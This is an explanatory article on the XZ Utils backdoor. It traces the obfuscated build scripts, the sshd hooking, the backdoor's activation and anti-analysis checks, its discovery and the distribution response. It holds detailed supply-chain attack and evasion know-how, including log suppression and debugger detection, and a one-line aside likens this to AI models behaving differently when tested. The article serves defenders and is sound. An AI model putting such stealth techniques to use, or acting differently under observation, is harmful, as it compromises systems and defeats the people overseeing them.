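When a machine built XZ 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 from a release archive, the altered macro file started a sequence of commands that put a malicious object file into liblzma. An object file is the machine code that a compiler makes from one source file, and a linker joins many of them into a library. During the sequence, a short hidden script, the extractor, unpacked a longer hidden script, the installer, which changed the build.

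Two people published detailed readings of these scripts within four days of the disclosure. The security researcher Gynvael Coldwind, in *xz/liblzma* (2024), worked out how Jia Tan had hidden each piece, and Cox went through the code almost line by line in *The xz attack shell script*. Their accounts agree on the order of events:

| Phase of the build | Input | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
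| Configuration | All of XZ's source files | Search for a marker | The name of the "corrupt" test file |
| Configuration | bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz | Swap four byte values, decompress | The extractor |
| Configuration | good-large_compressed.lzma | Remove the filler, drop the front part, decode the rest | The installer |
| Configuration | liblzma's Makefile | Insert new lines | A Makefile that runs both scripts again |
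| Compilation | good-large_compressed.lzma | Remove the filler, decrypt, decompress | The malicious object file |
| Compilation | The malicious object file and a genuine source file | Compile and merge | An altered object file, which the linker puts into liblzma |

### From the macro file to the extractor

The macro file's search pattern matched the corrupt test file because that file contained the words ####Hello#### and ####World####. These were the contents of its two valid streams, which the README described accurately. Both are readable without decompressing the file, so an ordinary text search finds them. They also look like what a programmer would type into a test file.

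The macro file found the test file by searching for a marker, so it never had to name the file. It also avoided naming the decompression program by taking the ending of the test file's name, "xz", and running that as the command. Someone who searched the added lines for the test file's name, or for any mention of xz, would have found neither. The build machine needed a working copy of xz to unpack the backdoor, but nearly all build machines had one, so an older, clean copy of the program unpacked the backdoor for the new version.

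The macro's command had to repair the file before decompressing it. It used a standard Unix tool for replacing characters to swap tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores. Making the same swap twice restores the original, so Jia Tan could have used the same command to damage the file. The swap produced a valid compressed file, and xz unpacked the extractor from it.

The command that read the test file was also disguised. It began with sed "r\n", which looks as if it deals with line endings because \n usually stands for a new line. Cox explains that it actually tells sed, a text-editing tool, to read in a file called \n. No such file exists, so sed passes its input on unchanged.

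The macro stored all this as text in a variable and had Autoconf add the variable to the commands the configure script runs at the end. Fernhout found the resulting command at line 25,655 of the configure script for 5.6.0. It consists of little more than the variable's name and an instruction to pass the result to a shell, the program that executes scripts. Even someone who reached that line would have had to trace several more variables back through the script to learn what it ran.

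### Cutting the installer out of the large test file

The extractor recovered the installer from good-large_compressed.lzma. It first decompressed the file, which gave blocks of filler alternating with blocks of data. Coldwind found that the first block of filler was the letter A repeated 1,024 times. A commenter on Coldwind's blog wondered whether the alternation was meant to make the file look like a test of how xz handles partly compressible data. That would have been a good cover story, but there is no way to confirm that it was the reason.

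The extractor then removed the filler. In version 5.6.1 it discarded 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, and did this 16 times. After discarding one more block of filler, it kept the last 939 bytes. The total kept was:

16 × 2,048 + 939 = 33,707 bytes

The front part of these 33,707 bytes was the object file, compressed and encrypted, and the rest was the installer. To skip the front part, the extractor used the command tail -c +31233, which starts its output at byte 31,233 and so drops the 31,232 bytes before it:

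33,707 − 31,232 = 2,475 bytes

These 2,475 bytes were the compressed installer. Cox writes that the command keeps the final 31,233 bytes, but tail would do that only without the plus sign. The mistake is easy to make because the neighbouring commands also have plus signs before their numbers, where the sign has no effect. The sizes confirm that the command kept only 2,475 bytes. If the installer had taken up 31,233 bytes, fewer than 2,500 would have been left for an object file of about 88 KB, and no compression program could plausibly shrink machine code that far.

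The extractor removed one more layer of obfuscation by replacing each of the 256 possible byte values with another according to a fixed table, which differed between the two releases. Cox suggests this layer was added in case anyone extracted exactly these bytes, who wouldn't recognise them as compressed data without making the replacement. The extractor then decompressed the result and passed it directly to a shell, so the installer ran without being saved as a file on the build machine.

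### Changing the build instructions

At this point the configure script had written the Makefiles, but the compiler hadn't produced any of liblzma's object files. The installer had nothing to merge the malicious object file with. It therefore edited liblzma's Makefile so that compilation would run it a second time. (It first made a long series of checks and stopped if any of them failed.)

The script added four variable definitions at scattered places in the Makefile, so that nobody would see them side by side. Their names began with am__, like those of the variables that Automake puts there. They look suspicious when read closely. For example, am__test_dir contains the path of a file rather than a directory.

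The installer also added a command to the instructions for linking liblzma. This command read the corrupt test file, repaired it, decompressed it and gave the result to a shell, just as the configure script had done. It began with "sed rpath", another way of passing the input on unchanged. The word rpath would look familiar to anyone who reads Makefiles because -rpath is a common linker option, but that option has nothing to do with sed.

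The installer put 14 settings copied from the Makefile in front of this command, including the compiler's name and the options for compiling and linking liblzma. On its second run, it used these settings to compile a source file and relink the library with the same options as the real build. Without them, the compilation might have failed, or the result might have looked different from a normal library. Cox thinks the settings are there "entirely as misdirection", but their use in his own listing of the script suggests a more practical purpose.

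One edit to the build file made the loader look up all of liblzma's references to other libraries as soon as a program starts, which the backdoor needed for its timing. Others turned off an optimisation that works across several source files and told the compiler to place each function in its own section. Cox isn't sure exactly why the backdoor needed these other edits, but thinks the usual optimisations might have interfered with it.

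Fernhout had trouble following the installer and asked on the mailing list whether it really ran twice. Cox's account shows that it did. To work in both runs, the extractor looked for config.status, a file the configure script creates, first in the current folder and then two folders up, because liblzma is compiled two folders down. The installer used the same file to tell the runs apart. If config.status was in the current folder, the installer edited the Makefile. If it wasn't, and the compiler had already produced liblzma's two checksum object files, the installer inserted the backdoor.

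*Build Code is Still Code* provides separate evidence of the second run. Its researchers wrote Foreman, a 177-line program that checks when each file was last opened, before and after each phase of a build. They set a rule that compilation must not open XZ's test files, then ran Foreman on a backdoored version of XZ. It issued two warnings, one for each test file containing the payload. Because the researchers chose the rule knowing about the attack, the result is better evidence about XZ than about Foreman's chances of catching an unknown attack.

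The rule was not applied to the configuration phase because that phase also opens test files and was expected to produce dozens of false alarms. Some of those alarms might have been real, because the altered macro opens all the test files when it searches every source file for its marker while the configure script runs.

### Merging the object file with a genuine one

During compilation, the extractor and the installer ran again. This time the installer retrieved the object file from the large test file. It removed the filler as before, then used the first 31,232 bytes of the data, which the extractor had skipped.

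This part was encrypted with a variant of RC4, an old cipher that turns a key into a long stream of bytes and combines the stream with the data. RC4 normally combines them with an operation called XOR, but this variant adds them. The installer did the decryption in AWK, a small text-processing language that comes with almost every Unix system. A commenter on Coldwind's blog explained that AWK has no XOR and that addition is just as secure. But the installer computed the key from a simple formula in its own code, so the encryption could only hide the object file from people who hadn't yet found the installer.

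The installer then decompressed the decrypted data and saved the object file. Cox quotes code from 5.6.1 that saves 88,664 bytes, but he gives the size as 88,792 when explaining it. Coldwind compared the two releases and found that the larger number belongs to 5.6.0 and the smaller to 5.6.1. He describes them as sizes of the compressed payload, but the command that cuts the data to this length comes after the decompression, so they are the sizes of the object file itself.

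The same arithmetic works for both releases, with all sizes in bytes:

| | 5.6.0 | 5.6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data left after removing the filler | 33,492 | 33,707 |
| Front part, containing the object file | 31,264 | 31,232 |
| Compressed installer | 2,228 | 2,475 |
| Object file after decompression | 88,792 | 88,664 |

The installer saved the malicious file as liblzma_la-crc64-fast.o. The genuine object file, liblzma_la-crc64_fast.o, had an underscore instead of a hyphen before "fast". It was compiled from crc64_fast.c, the source file for one of liblzma's checksum routines, which detect damage to compressed data.

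The installer compiled crc64_fast.c again with a small change, merged the malicious file into the result, and replaced the genuine object file with the new one. The new file still computed checksums correctly, whereas swapping in the malicious file alone would have broken liblzma by removing its checksum routine. The installer also had to make liblzma call the malicious code, because no part of the library already did, so adding the malicious file alongside the genuine one would have had no effect.

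The installer changed a function that decides which version of the checksum routine to use. That function normally calls is_arch_extension_supported, which checks whether the processor can run the faster version. The installer changed the call to _is_arch_extension_supported and added a new function with that name. The new function looks much like the original and returns the same result, but it checks the processor by calling _get_cpuid, which was in the malicious object file, and that call started the backdoor.

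The installer made this change while passing the source code to the compiler, without saving the modified version, so the copy of crc64_fast.c on the build machine remained identical to the one in the repository. The installer also set the compiler to record the original file's name in the debugging information, so a developer who later stepped through the library would be directed to the unmodified source.

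The script made the same edit to crc32_fast.c, the source file for a second checksum routine, but didn't merge the malicious object file there. Cox thinks one edited function should have been enough and guesses that the other was edited for consistency in a debugger. But when Freund traced the backdoor, the first call, from the 32-bit routine, only increased a counter, and the main work began with the second call, from the 64-bit routine. If the code depended on that counter, it needed both calls.

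Finally, the installer tested whether the library would link with the new object files. It then deleted the library it had just made and let the normal build remake it from the same files. If a compilation or the link failed, it restored the genuine object files, and the person building XZ got a clean library and no error message. If everything succeeded, it deleted its backups and the separate malicious file. The script Cox lists never removes the lines it added to the Makefile, so anyone who kept the build folder could still have found them. Cox therefore exaggerates slightly when he writes that this left no trace.

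### An update mechanism for the backdoor

Version 5.6.1 added a way to extend the installer. On each of its two runs, the new installer searched the test files for a pair of odd six-character strings, a different pair each time. If it found both strings of a pair in one file, it took the bytes between them, decoded and decompressed them, and ran the result as a script. (Coldwind's description has the strings in two separate files, but the code stops unless they are in the same one.)

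Coldwind found none of these strings in the archives of either release, so the mechanism had nothing to run yet. He and Cox both think it was meant for later updates. Jia Tan had just had to replace both payload files and invent a reason for the change. With the new mechanism, the next fix could have come in a new test file, which would have been easier to explain than another change to the old ones.

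The macro file would not have had to change either. Distributions would still have needed a new release archive to get the update, but its build-to-host.m4 could have been identical to the one they had already accepted. The additional script could have contained any commands, and they would have run on the distributions' own build machines with whatever access the build had.

The installer also contains several instructions to run the contents of variables with meaningless names such as zrKcVq, which nothing in the script sets. Cox suggests that Jia Tan may have used these instructions for debugging or as further places to attach new code.

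### What happened when the SSH server started

The finished library did nothing unusual until a program loaded it. On distributions that had patched sshd to notify systemd, sshd loaded the library each time it started.

A program has a table with an entry for the address of each library function it uses. The loader fills in these addresses when the program runs, because they depend on where it puts each library in memory. Many programs, including sshd, have the loader fill the whole table at the start and then make it read-only, so that an attacker who later exploits a bug in the program can't redirect a function call by overwriting the table.

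The library contains several versions of each indirect function, so the loader gets the address by calling a resolver, a small function in the library that chooses a version and returns its address. The function that the installer had changed in crc64_fast.c was a resolver. Resolvers run while the loader is filling in the table, before sshd has executed any of its own code. The loader has to finish filling in the table before making it read-only, so this protection also guaranteed that the backdoor would run while it could still change the table.

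It isn't clear whether indirect functions were added to XZ for this purpose. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, the patches that added them came from a new contributor who used the name Hans Jansen. In 2024, someone using the same name urged Debian and other distributions to adopt the new release. Przymus and Durieux note that the contributor's GitHub activity stopped abruptly after a few patches, which required specific expertise, but they leave open whether the patches were part of the attack. The later lobbying is harder to explain innocently than the patches.

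The backdoor targeted the table entry for RSA_public_decrypt, a function in the OpenSSL cryptography library. OpenSSH calls this function to check signatures made with RSA, a widely used type of cryptographic key. The function's name is misleading, although checking an RSA signature does involve a decryption step, as the Linux news site LWN explains.

The loader processed liblzma before many of the other libraries, so the address of RSA_public_decrypt might not have been available yet when the resolver ran. If the backdoor had written to the function's entry at once, the loader could have overwritten it later with the right address.

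The backdoor got around this with an audit hook, which makes the loader call a chosen piece of code whenever it looks up a function. Using a debugger, Freund saw the backdoor install a hook that ran as the loader worked through sshd's functions. When the loader reached RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor wrote the address of its own function into the table and removed the hook. Shortly afterwards the loader made the table read-only, which protected the false address too.

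Freund also recorded a login with a public key. When sshd checked the signature, the call that should have gone to OpenSSL went to liblzma instead. The code in liblzma then called OpenSSL, presumably to carry out the normal check, which would explain why ordinary users could still log in. Freund stressed that he was not a security researcher, and when he published his findings he hadn't worked out what the code in liblzma was checking for.

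### What the holder of the private key could do

*XZ backdoor: Hook analysis* (2024), by the security company Kaspersky, gives the most detailed account of that code. It examines the object file and its behavior inside OpenSSH 9.7p1, the latest version at the time.

An attacker connected to the server like any other client and offered an RSA certificate as proof of identity. An RSA public key consists of two numbers. The larger one, the modulus, is usually hundreds of digits long and is normally the product of two secret prime numbers. Because the client supplies the modulus, the attacker could use it to send a message to the backdoor.

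The replacement function first took three numbers from the start of the modulus, multiplied two of them and added the third. If the result was 0, 1, 2 or 3, the function treated it as a command number and read the rest of the modulus. An ordinary key would almost never produce such a small result, so the backdoor ignored nearly all normal logins after this one calculation.

It then decrypted the message and checked its signature. The decryption key gave little protection because it was the first 32 bytes of a public key hidden in liblzma, and anyone with a copy of the library could extract it, as Kaspersky's researchers did. But signing a message required the matching private key, which was not in the library, so even someone who had taken the whole backdoor apart couldn't have used it. The signature scheme was Ed448, for which no practical way of forging signatures is known.

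The signed data included a hash of the server's public key, so a message recorded on its way to one server would not work against any other.

The public key wasn't stored anywhere in the object file as data, which at first baffled Kaspersky's researchers. Jia Tan, or whoever wrote this code, had spread it across the backdoor's own instructions. Processors of this type have two ways of encoding some simple instructions, such as copying a value from one register to another. Both encodings do the same thing, so the choice between them can represent a 0 or a 1. The backdoor scanned 456 of its instructions and took one bit from each, which gives 57 bytes, the length of an Ed448 public key.

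A message with a valid signature could contain one of four commands. Command 2 ran any system command the attacker chose under any user account, including root, which has unlimited rights. Command 1 changed sshd so that it accepted any user name with any password. Command 0 altered the check on public keys so that the attacker could send further instructions or log in with a fake key. Commands 0 and 1 also allowed root to log in even if the server's administrator had forbidden it. Command 3 ended the session.

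*On the critical path to implant backdoors* says the backdoor let an attacker run commands, and Przymus and Durieux add that it also allowed login with any password. In every case the backdoor acted before sshd had finished checking who was connecting, so the attacker needed no account on the machine.

The backdoor could also hide the attacker's activity from the server's logs. After processing a message, it replaced the attacker's key with an empty one so that sshd wouldn't log the contents. It could also intercept sshd's log messages and suppress nearly all of them. It let through notices that a connection had closed, and it changed reports of successful logins into reports of failed ones.

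## When the backdoor stayed inactive, and how it was discovered

Compiling XZ 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 from the release archive could still produce a clean library, because the backdoor's installer quit silently unless the build met a list of conditions. Even when a library contained the backdoor, it was mostly inactive outside an SSH server that had started in the normal way. These conditions hid the backdoor from many people who might have investigated, but not from everyone. Freund noticed faults in a running system and eventually traced them to the release archive.

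### Builds that produced a clean library

Cox goes through the installer's checks one by one in *The xz attack shell script*. These were the main ones:

| The installer required | This excluded |
|---|---|
| An x86-64 processor and Linux | Other processors and operating systems |
| Support for indirect functions | Systems without the feature, and builds with it switched off |
| A shared liblzma | Builds that made only a static library |
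| A compiler called gcc, and the GNU linker | Builds with Clang or another linker |
| XZ's checksum code in the expected form | Source code that somebody had patched in those places |
| A Debian or RPM package build | Compiling by hand, and distributions with other package formats |

The first requirement made sense because the hidden object file was machine code for x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers. But Jia Tan got the check wrong. It stopped the installer only if the processor was another type and the system's name ended in "linux-gnu", so an x86-64 machine with a different operating system passed. Jia Tan may have noticed this, because the extractor in 5.6.1 begins by checking for Linux five times in a row. The 5.6.1 installer also checks for Linux, but that check does nothing because the spaces around an equals sign are missing.

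The backdoor required indirect functions because it started from a resolver. Freund concluded that it could probably work only on systems with glibc, the GNU version of the standard C library, which most Linux distributions use.

The last check in the table looked for either of two signs that a distribution was building a package. One was the file debian/rules, which contains the build instructions in a Debian source package. The other was the variable RPM_ARCH set to x86_64, which is present during builds of RPM packages, the format Fedora and openSUSE use. Freund thought this check was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Someone who heard a rumour about XZ and compiled the archive with the usual commands would have got a clean library, and could reasonably have decided that the rumour was false.

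The check only looked for the file, so anyone who knew about it could have passed by compiling by hand inside Debian's source package. But even then the result was unpredictable. In *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Freund said the backdoor sometimes disappeared when he rebuilt the library and came back when he rebuilt it again. One cause was a timing bug in the altered Makefile, which could fail if the machine ran too many compilation jobs at once.

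### Conditions when the server started

A backdoored library made further checks when a program loaded it. Freund worked out some of them by experiment:

- The program had to have been started as /usr/sbin/sshd.
- The variable TERM had to be absent.
- The variable LANG had to be present.
- LD_DEBUG and LD_PROFILE, two variables that make the loader report on its own work, had to be absent.
- The backdoor appeared to detect some debugging tools. These included rr, which records a program so that a developer can replay it, and in some situations the common debugger gdb.

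These variables are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. TERM describes the user's terminal, so it is normally present when someone types a command, but not when systemd starts a service in the background. An administrator who suspected sshd and ran it from a terminal to watch it would therefore have seen a healthy server. Freund ran into exactly this problem. (Testers of AI models have a similar worry about models that behave differently when they are being tested.)

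He could study the checks without a running server or a login by having sshd print its help text, because the backdoor's slow work took place while the loader was still preparing sshd. With LANG as the only environment variable, the command took about half a second on his older machine. When he added TERM or turned on the loader's reports, it took about a hundredth of a second.

Freund's list is incomplete, as he said. He had not fully traced some other checks, and he thought the backdoor might also activate in programs other than sshd, because many servers load libsystemd.

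### The first errors and the fixes in 5.6.1

To make its run-time checks, the backdoor had to run some of its code in any program that loaded liblzma. A bug in this code caused errors in programs unrelated to SSH.

Freund works on PostgreSQL, an open-source database. On about 27 February, the day after Debian's unstable branch received XZ 5.6.0, his automated tests of PostgreSQL began to fail. The tests ran under Valgrind, a tool that reports when a program uses memory incorrectly. He started to investigate, but he couldn't work out what the disguised build code did before he had to travel. He suppressed the warning and hoped a new version would fix it.

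The Valgrind errors depended on frame pointers, values that a program can keep in memory so that profiling tools can reconstruct which function called which. As Freund understands it, the backdoor relied on certain data being at a fixed place in memory, and frame pointers shifted that place. He used them in his tests to make profiling easier, and Fedora had just started to use them by default. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Valgrind errors began to appear in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, and the error messages included _get_cpuid, the function through which the backdoor started.

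Jia Tan now needed to make a repair without attracting questions, and a real bug helped. Gentoo users had been reporting crashes in XZ since 24 February, which Cox thinks came from a genuine fault in the new indirect-function code. On 5 March, Jia Tan committed two fixes for the fault that Cox also considers genuine. To anyone following the project, this would have looked like a maintainer promptly fixing early problems in a new feature.

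A commit that changed liblzma's checksum code was publicly presented as a fix for the Valgrind errors. Cox calls it "a misdirection, but an effective one". The actual fix was in the two replacement test files, which Jia Tan explained with the story about random data and a constant seed. Without the first commit, a developer might have noticed that the errors stopped when the two test files were replaced, even though test data should not affect memory errors in the finished library.

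Jia Tan also pressed distributions to adopt the new releases, and began emailing Richard W.M. Jones, a Fedora packager, on 27 February. On 25 March, Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, with support from other email addresses that don't seem to appear anywhere else. Debian adopted it on 27 March, and the next day Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

Gentoo doesn't make Debian or RPM packages, so the backdoor's installer probably stopped before adding anything to the library. A Gentoo developer who tried to reproduce Fedora's Valgrind errors would have found none, and might have blamed Fedora.

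### From a benchmark to the release archive

In late March, Freund was testing a colleague's change to PostgreSQL that was meant to make reading from disk more efficient. He wanted to be sure that it didn't slow down work on data already in memory. He was looking for a difference of 1 or 2 per cent, but his measurements varied too much to detect one that small, so he checked what else the machine was doing.

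Freund saw sshd processes occasionally using a surprising amount of processor time. The machine was on the public internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in to any SSH server they find. Their attempts were failing because the user names were wrong, and rejecting them should have taken almost no work. Freund said on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that he stopped and restarted his investigation a couple of times.

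A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, showed that sshd was spending its time in liblzma. This made no sense for a failed login, because sshd had nothing to compress. The profiler also couldn't name the functions involved, although he had installed the information it needed. He took a while to remember the Valgrind errors, and was glad that his command history still showed what he had looked at a month earlier.

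According to a popular version of the story, Freund noticed that his logins were half a second slow. He calls that a myth. The delay was real, but he measured it only after the profiler had made him suspicious. He timed a login with a user name that didn't exist:

| | Before | With the backdoored library |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 0.299 s | 0.807 s |
| Processor time used by the login program | 0.202 s | 0.202 s |

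The program on the user's side did the same amount of work both times, so it must have spent the extra half second waiting for the server. He could tell at once from the delay whether the backdoor was active, without using a debugger that the backdoor might detect.

He then found that sshd spent this half second before reaching the start of its own code. Loading very large libraries can slow a program at that stage, but sshd's libraries are small and should not have taken that long. When he stepped through the instructions, he saw that _get_cpuid, which should make a quick query to the processor, was doing far more than that. Because the debugger was unreliable, he used a feature of Intel processors that records every branch a program takes. He compared recordings with the backdoor active and inactive to see where they diverged.

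The half-second delay was a side effect of how the backdoor was hidden. Its object file contained no readable function names, so that nobody could find them with a text search. To locate the functions it needed, the backdoor ran every name in the loaded libraries through a slow, character-by-character matching routine. Freund thinks he would not have noticed anything if the backdoor had done less of this matching.

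He then tried to build the library himself, but the difference between XZ's repository and its release archives misled him. He had downloaded the source archive that GitHub generates from the repository, so his build was clean, while Debian's package contained the backdoor. It looked as if someone had broken into Debian or its packager was to blame, and he began writing a report to Debian's security team.

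He was also puzzled that Debian's build compiled the same source file more than once and got different results. One object file was about 50 KB larger than before. Compilers normally produce nearly the same output from the same input, so this convinced him that something was badly wrong. He traced the difference to the altered macro file in Debian's copy of the source, and only then checked XZ's own release archives and found the file there too.

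Freund disclosed the backdoor publicly a few days after he first became seriously suspicious. He told Debian and a private mailing list for distributions on 28 March, and published his findings the next day. He didn't tell the XZ project, because the person who had committed the test files was also its security contact. Some people later complained that even one day of secrecy was too long. Freund had wanted to give the distributions time to prepare a safe package, because he didn't yet know that the backdoor required a private key and feared that anyone who read his findings could use it.

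### How far the releases spread

The disclosure came 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Several distributions had shipped one or both of the bad releases by then, but the backdoor could work only in those where the build met the installer's conditions and sshd loaded the library.

| Distribution | Where the releases appeared | Could the backdoor work in sshd? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Testing, unstable and experimental | Yes, on x86-64 |
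| Fedora | Rawhide (the development version) and the Fedora 40 beta | Yes, on x86-64 |
| openSUSE | Tumbleweed | Probably, on x86-64 |
| Arch Linux, Gentoo, NixOS | Their own packages | No, because of both the package format and the unpatched sshd |

Tumbleweed, which LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* lists among the affected systems, is the main one that was not a test version. It is a rolling distribution, so users get new versions continuously instead of waiting for a numbered release, and many use it as their everyday system.

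Debian's *CVE 2024 3094* page lists its stable releases buster, bullseye and bookworm as unaffected because they never contained the backdoor code. This matters because organisations usually run their servers on stable releases.

Debian's security advisory *DSA-5649-1* (Bonaccorso, 2024), published on 29 March, the day of the disclosure, lists compromised packages from 5.5.1alpha, a development version uploaded on 1 February, to 5.6.1. The payload's test files entered the repository on 23 February, so the 1 February package could not have contained the backdoor in its known form. The wider range was most likely a precaution, since nobody knew on the day of the disclosure when the attack had begun.

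Debian's replacement package went back to XZ's 5.4.5 code, although Jia Tan had made that archive too and Collin's later review was not yet available. Package managers install a package as an update only if its version number is higher than the installed one, so Debian numbered the replacement 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1.

Going back to an old version did not rule out that the affected machines had already damaged something else, since distributions compile their packages on machines that may be running recent software. On 30 March, Debian stopped building packages to reinstall its build machines from the stable release. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, removed and rebuilt every compiled package for the upcoming Ubuntu 24.04 and postponed its beta by a week. No finished Ubuntu release was affected.

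Copies of the backdoored library survived in some container images, which are packaged sets of files, often including much of a Linux distribution, from which people can start isolated programs. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Binarly found at least 35 images on Docker Hub, the largest public collection, that still contained the backdoor. Some were Debian's own images, which its developers declined to remove. They said these were old development builds kept for historical purposes, and that nobody should be using them in place of newer ones.

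The direct danger from these images is small. An attacker would need the private key and a network connection to a container running the patched SSH server, and most containers don't run an SSH server. But people often build new images on top of old ones and keep their libraries, so deleting the old images would have been safer. Anyone who wants them for research could get them from an archive with a clear warning.

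### How much of the discovery was luck

In *A backdoor in xz* on LWN, Freund (andresfreund, 2024) wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences". He has since listed quite a few. In other years, he would have been finishing his own work at that point in PostgreSQL's schedule and might not have been measuring performance. He had turned off a feature that briefly raises the processor's speed, which made the bursts of activity last longer. He had also disabled password logins; otherwise, he might have assumed that sshd was spending the time checking passwords.

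The timing was probably the luckiest part of the discovery. Freund isn't sure he would have found the backdoor if Debian had already moved to 5.6.1, or if the Valgrind errors hadn't made him wary. Debian moved to 5.6.1 on 27 March, 18 days after its release and one day before he reported the problem.

But some of the symptoms Freund stumbled on existed because other people had made the attack difficult. Because of sshd's read-only table, the backdoor had to start its work so early that it couldn't yet call ordinary library functions. That required complicated code, which tends to cause errors and delays. Freund told Oxide and Friends that he used to be sceptical of protections that slow down every program and only inconvenience an attacker. He now thinks more of them, because an attacker who has to work around them is more likely to be noticed.

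He also suspects that the systemd project's plan to drop liblzma hurried Jia Tan into releasing slow code. The dates only weakly support this. The proposal to remove the library came on 29 February, five days after 5.6.0, so it can't have prompted that release. Cox notes that developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January. Jia Tan might have been following their discussions, but there is no evidence of that. Even if the change had defeated the attack, it would not have revealed the backdoor.

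Freund is unsure how long the backdoor would otherwise have lasted. He doubts it would have lasted years if the code had stayed slow, since others could have noticed the same processor use, although people tolerate a lot of unexplained processor use. He is less confident about what would have happened if a later release had cut the delay to a few milliseconds. In that case, he thinks the most likely way to find it would have been to investigate an actual break-in. Even that would have been harder than usual, because the backdoor could suppress sshd's log messages.

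Freund and the people testing Red Hat's distributions had seen the Valgrind errors by early March, but nobody traced them to the backdoor then. Version 5.6.1 was intended to stop the errors. More testing of the same sort would therefore not have reliably caught the backdoor, and neither would compiling the archive by hand or running sshd from a terminal.

Freund thinks Jia Tan could have committed the trigger to the repository without anyone noticing. He may be right, given that the altered line was readable on Debian's website for about a month. But there it was part of a large import of files from a new release. A commit to XZ's own repository would have shown the same 28 lines on their own, and Collin, who still read and reworked other parts of the build, might have asked why they were there.

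## Checking a release archive against its repository

In March 2024, XZ's repository and release archives were both public, so a distribution could have checked one against the other before building version 5.6.1. It could have compared the files, regenerated the build files, or recreated the archive from the tagged commit. It could also have ignored the archive and built from the repository. Debian regenerated the build files but still shipped the backdoor.

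### Comparing the files

A packager can compare the two directly by unpacking the archive, checking out the tagged commit and running a program that lists every difference. Stenberg wrote in 2021 that he knew of nobody who usually did this. Russo (2024), in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, told Debian's developers on the night the backdoor was disclosed that he typically does so whenever he packages something.

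For XZ 5.6.1 the comparison would have listed build-to-host.m4, along with a great deal else. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by a Debian developer, shows how much. The audit uses git-buildpackage, a Debian tool that can record the difference between a project's tag and its archive as a separate commit. For XZ 5.8.1, which Collin signed in April 2025, the files that exist only in the archive include these:

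| Only in the 5.8.1 archive | Lines |
|---|---|
| The configure script | 26,434 |
| ChangeLog, a log of changes | 17,392 |
| 16 macro files in the m4 folder | 12,692 |
| ltmain.sh, a script for building libraries | 11,524 |
| Eight other helper scripts | 7,000 |

The whole listing has more than 80,000 lines of text, plus translations in binary form. The difference for 5.6.1 can't have been much smaller, since the configure script alone had more than 25,000 lines in 5.6.0.

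Some packagers instead compare a new archive with the previous one, which avoids most of this noise. But build-to-host.m4 was new in 5.6.0, so the whole file would have appeared as an addition and the altered lines would not have stood out. Its addition was not suspicious either, because newer versions of gettext, the GNU tool for translating a program's messages, include the file.

The changes stand out when the file is compared with Gnulib's original. Collin Funk posted that comparison in reply to Freund on the evening of the disclosure. It took him a single command, but he already knew which file to look at.

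The audit concludes that a diligent Debian packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor. A very experienced Autotools user might have noticed the serial number 30, but according to the audit, checking each macro file against the copies in other packages would take an "insane amount" of extra work. That is true of checking by hand, but a program could do it with little effort, because thousands of packages contain copies of the same few macro files. It could flag any copy that matched no known version. It would also flag copies that honest projects had edited, so someone would still have to review the results.

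Harmless differences are common in other kinds of software too. With the XZ attack in mind, lawngno.me's *999 crates of Rust on the wall* (June 2024) compared the most popular Rust packages with their repositories. About 83% of the current versions matched. The remaining packages, roughly 170, showed no signs of malice, but somebody would still have to explain their differences.

Packages that contain generated code can have far more differences from their repositories. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) counts 123,000 "phantom files" in updates on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. These are files in a package that have no counterpart in its repository. About 89% were JavaScript files, many of which may have been translated from another language during the build. On PyPI, the registry for Python, one package accounted for 84% of the phantom files because it included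 the source of its project's website.

A long list of phantom files may also mean that the registry links to the wrong repository. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on reproducible packages, describes a study of about 14,000 Python packages in which the number of phantom files helped tell the right repository from a wrong one.

One proposal for NixOS was to automate this kind of comparison. Malka thinks it can't work as a general rule because archives often differ from the repository for good reasons. A build that stopped at every difference would have stopped for nearly every release of XZ.

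Comparison is more useful when a package should be identical to a known good copy. Markovic (2026), in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, reports that a tampered version of Anthropic's extension for code editors was available in the Cursor editor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. The attacker had put malicious code in front of what otherwise looked like the standard program. The good copy here would be Anthropic's own build, not a public repository, so the parallel with XZ is partial.

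### Regenerating the build files

A packager can regenerate the build files with Autoconf by adding just one command to the build. For 5.6.1, this should have produced a clean configure script, provided that it also replaced the altered macro file.

Bunk (2024), in *New supply-chain security tool*, confirms that Debian regenerated the Autoconf files when it built the backdoored XZ packages. The build ran `autoreconf` with the `--force` option, which many packagers believed would replace every copied macro file with the version installed on the build machine.

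In fact autoreconf keeps whichever copy has the higher serial number. Jover (2024), a Debian developer replying to Russo in the same thread, worked out what this meant for XZ:

1. Jia Tan prepared the archive with gettext 0.22.4. In that version, a macro file called gettext.m4 calls the macro in build-to-host.m4.
2. Debian had gettext 0.21, in which gettext.m4 makes no such call.
3. If autoreconf had installed Debian's older gettext.m4, nothing would have called the altered macro, and the new configure script would not have contained the trigger.
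4. The gettext.m4 in the archive had a higher serial number because it was newer, so autoreconf left it in place. It went on calling the altered macro.

The altered build-to-host.m4 survived in Debian in March 2024 because of the ordinary serial number of a different, unaltered file, not because of its own serial number of 30. The 30 would have mattered later, when Debian moved to a newer gettext that came with its own build-to-host.m4.

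Jones (2024) found that autoreconf on Fedora replaced the altered file only if he deleted it first. Fedora 39 had its own copy with the serial number 1. When a Fedora user lowered the number in XZ's copy to 0, autoreconf replaced the file, but it kept the file with any number above 1. Gnulib's genuine number, 3, would therefore have been enough to prevent replacement on Fedora 39. But the audit of XZ 5.8.1 mentions copies numbered 5a and 5b in other Debian packages, and those would have replaced a copy numbered 3. Jia Tan probably chose 30 so that the file would survive years of updates.

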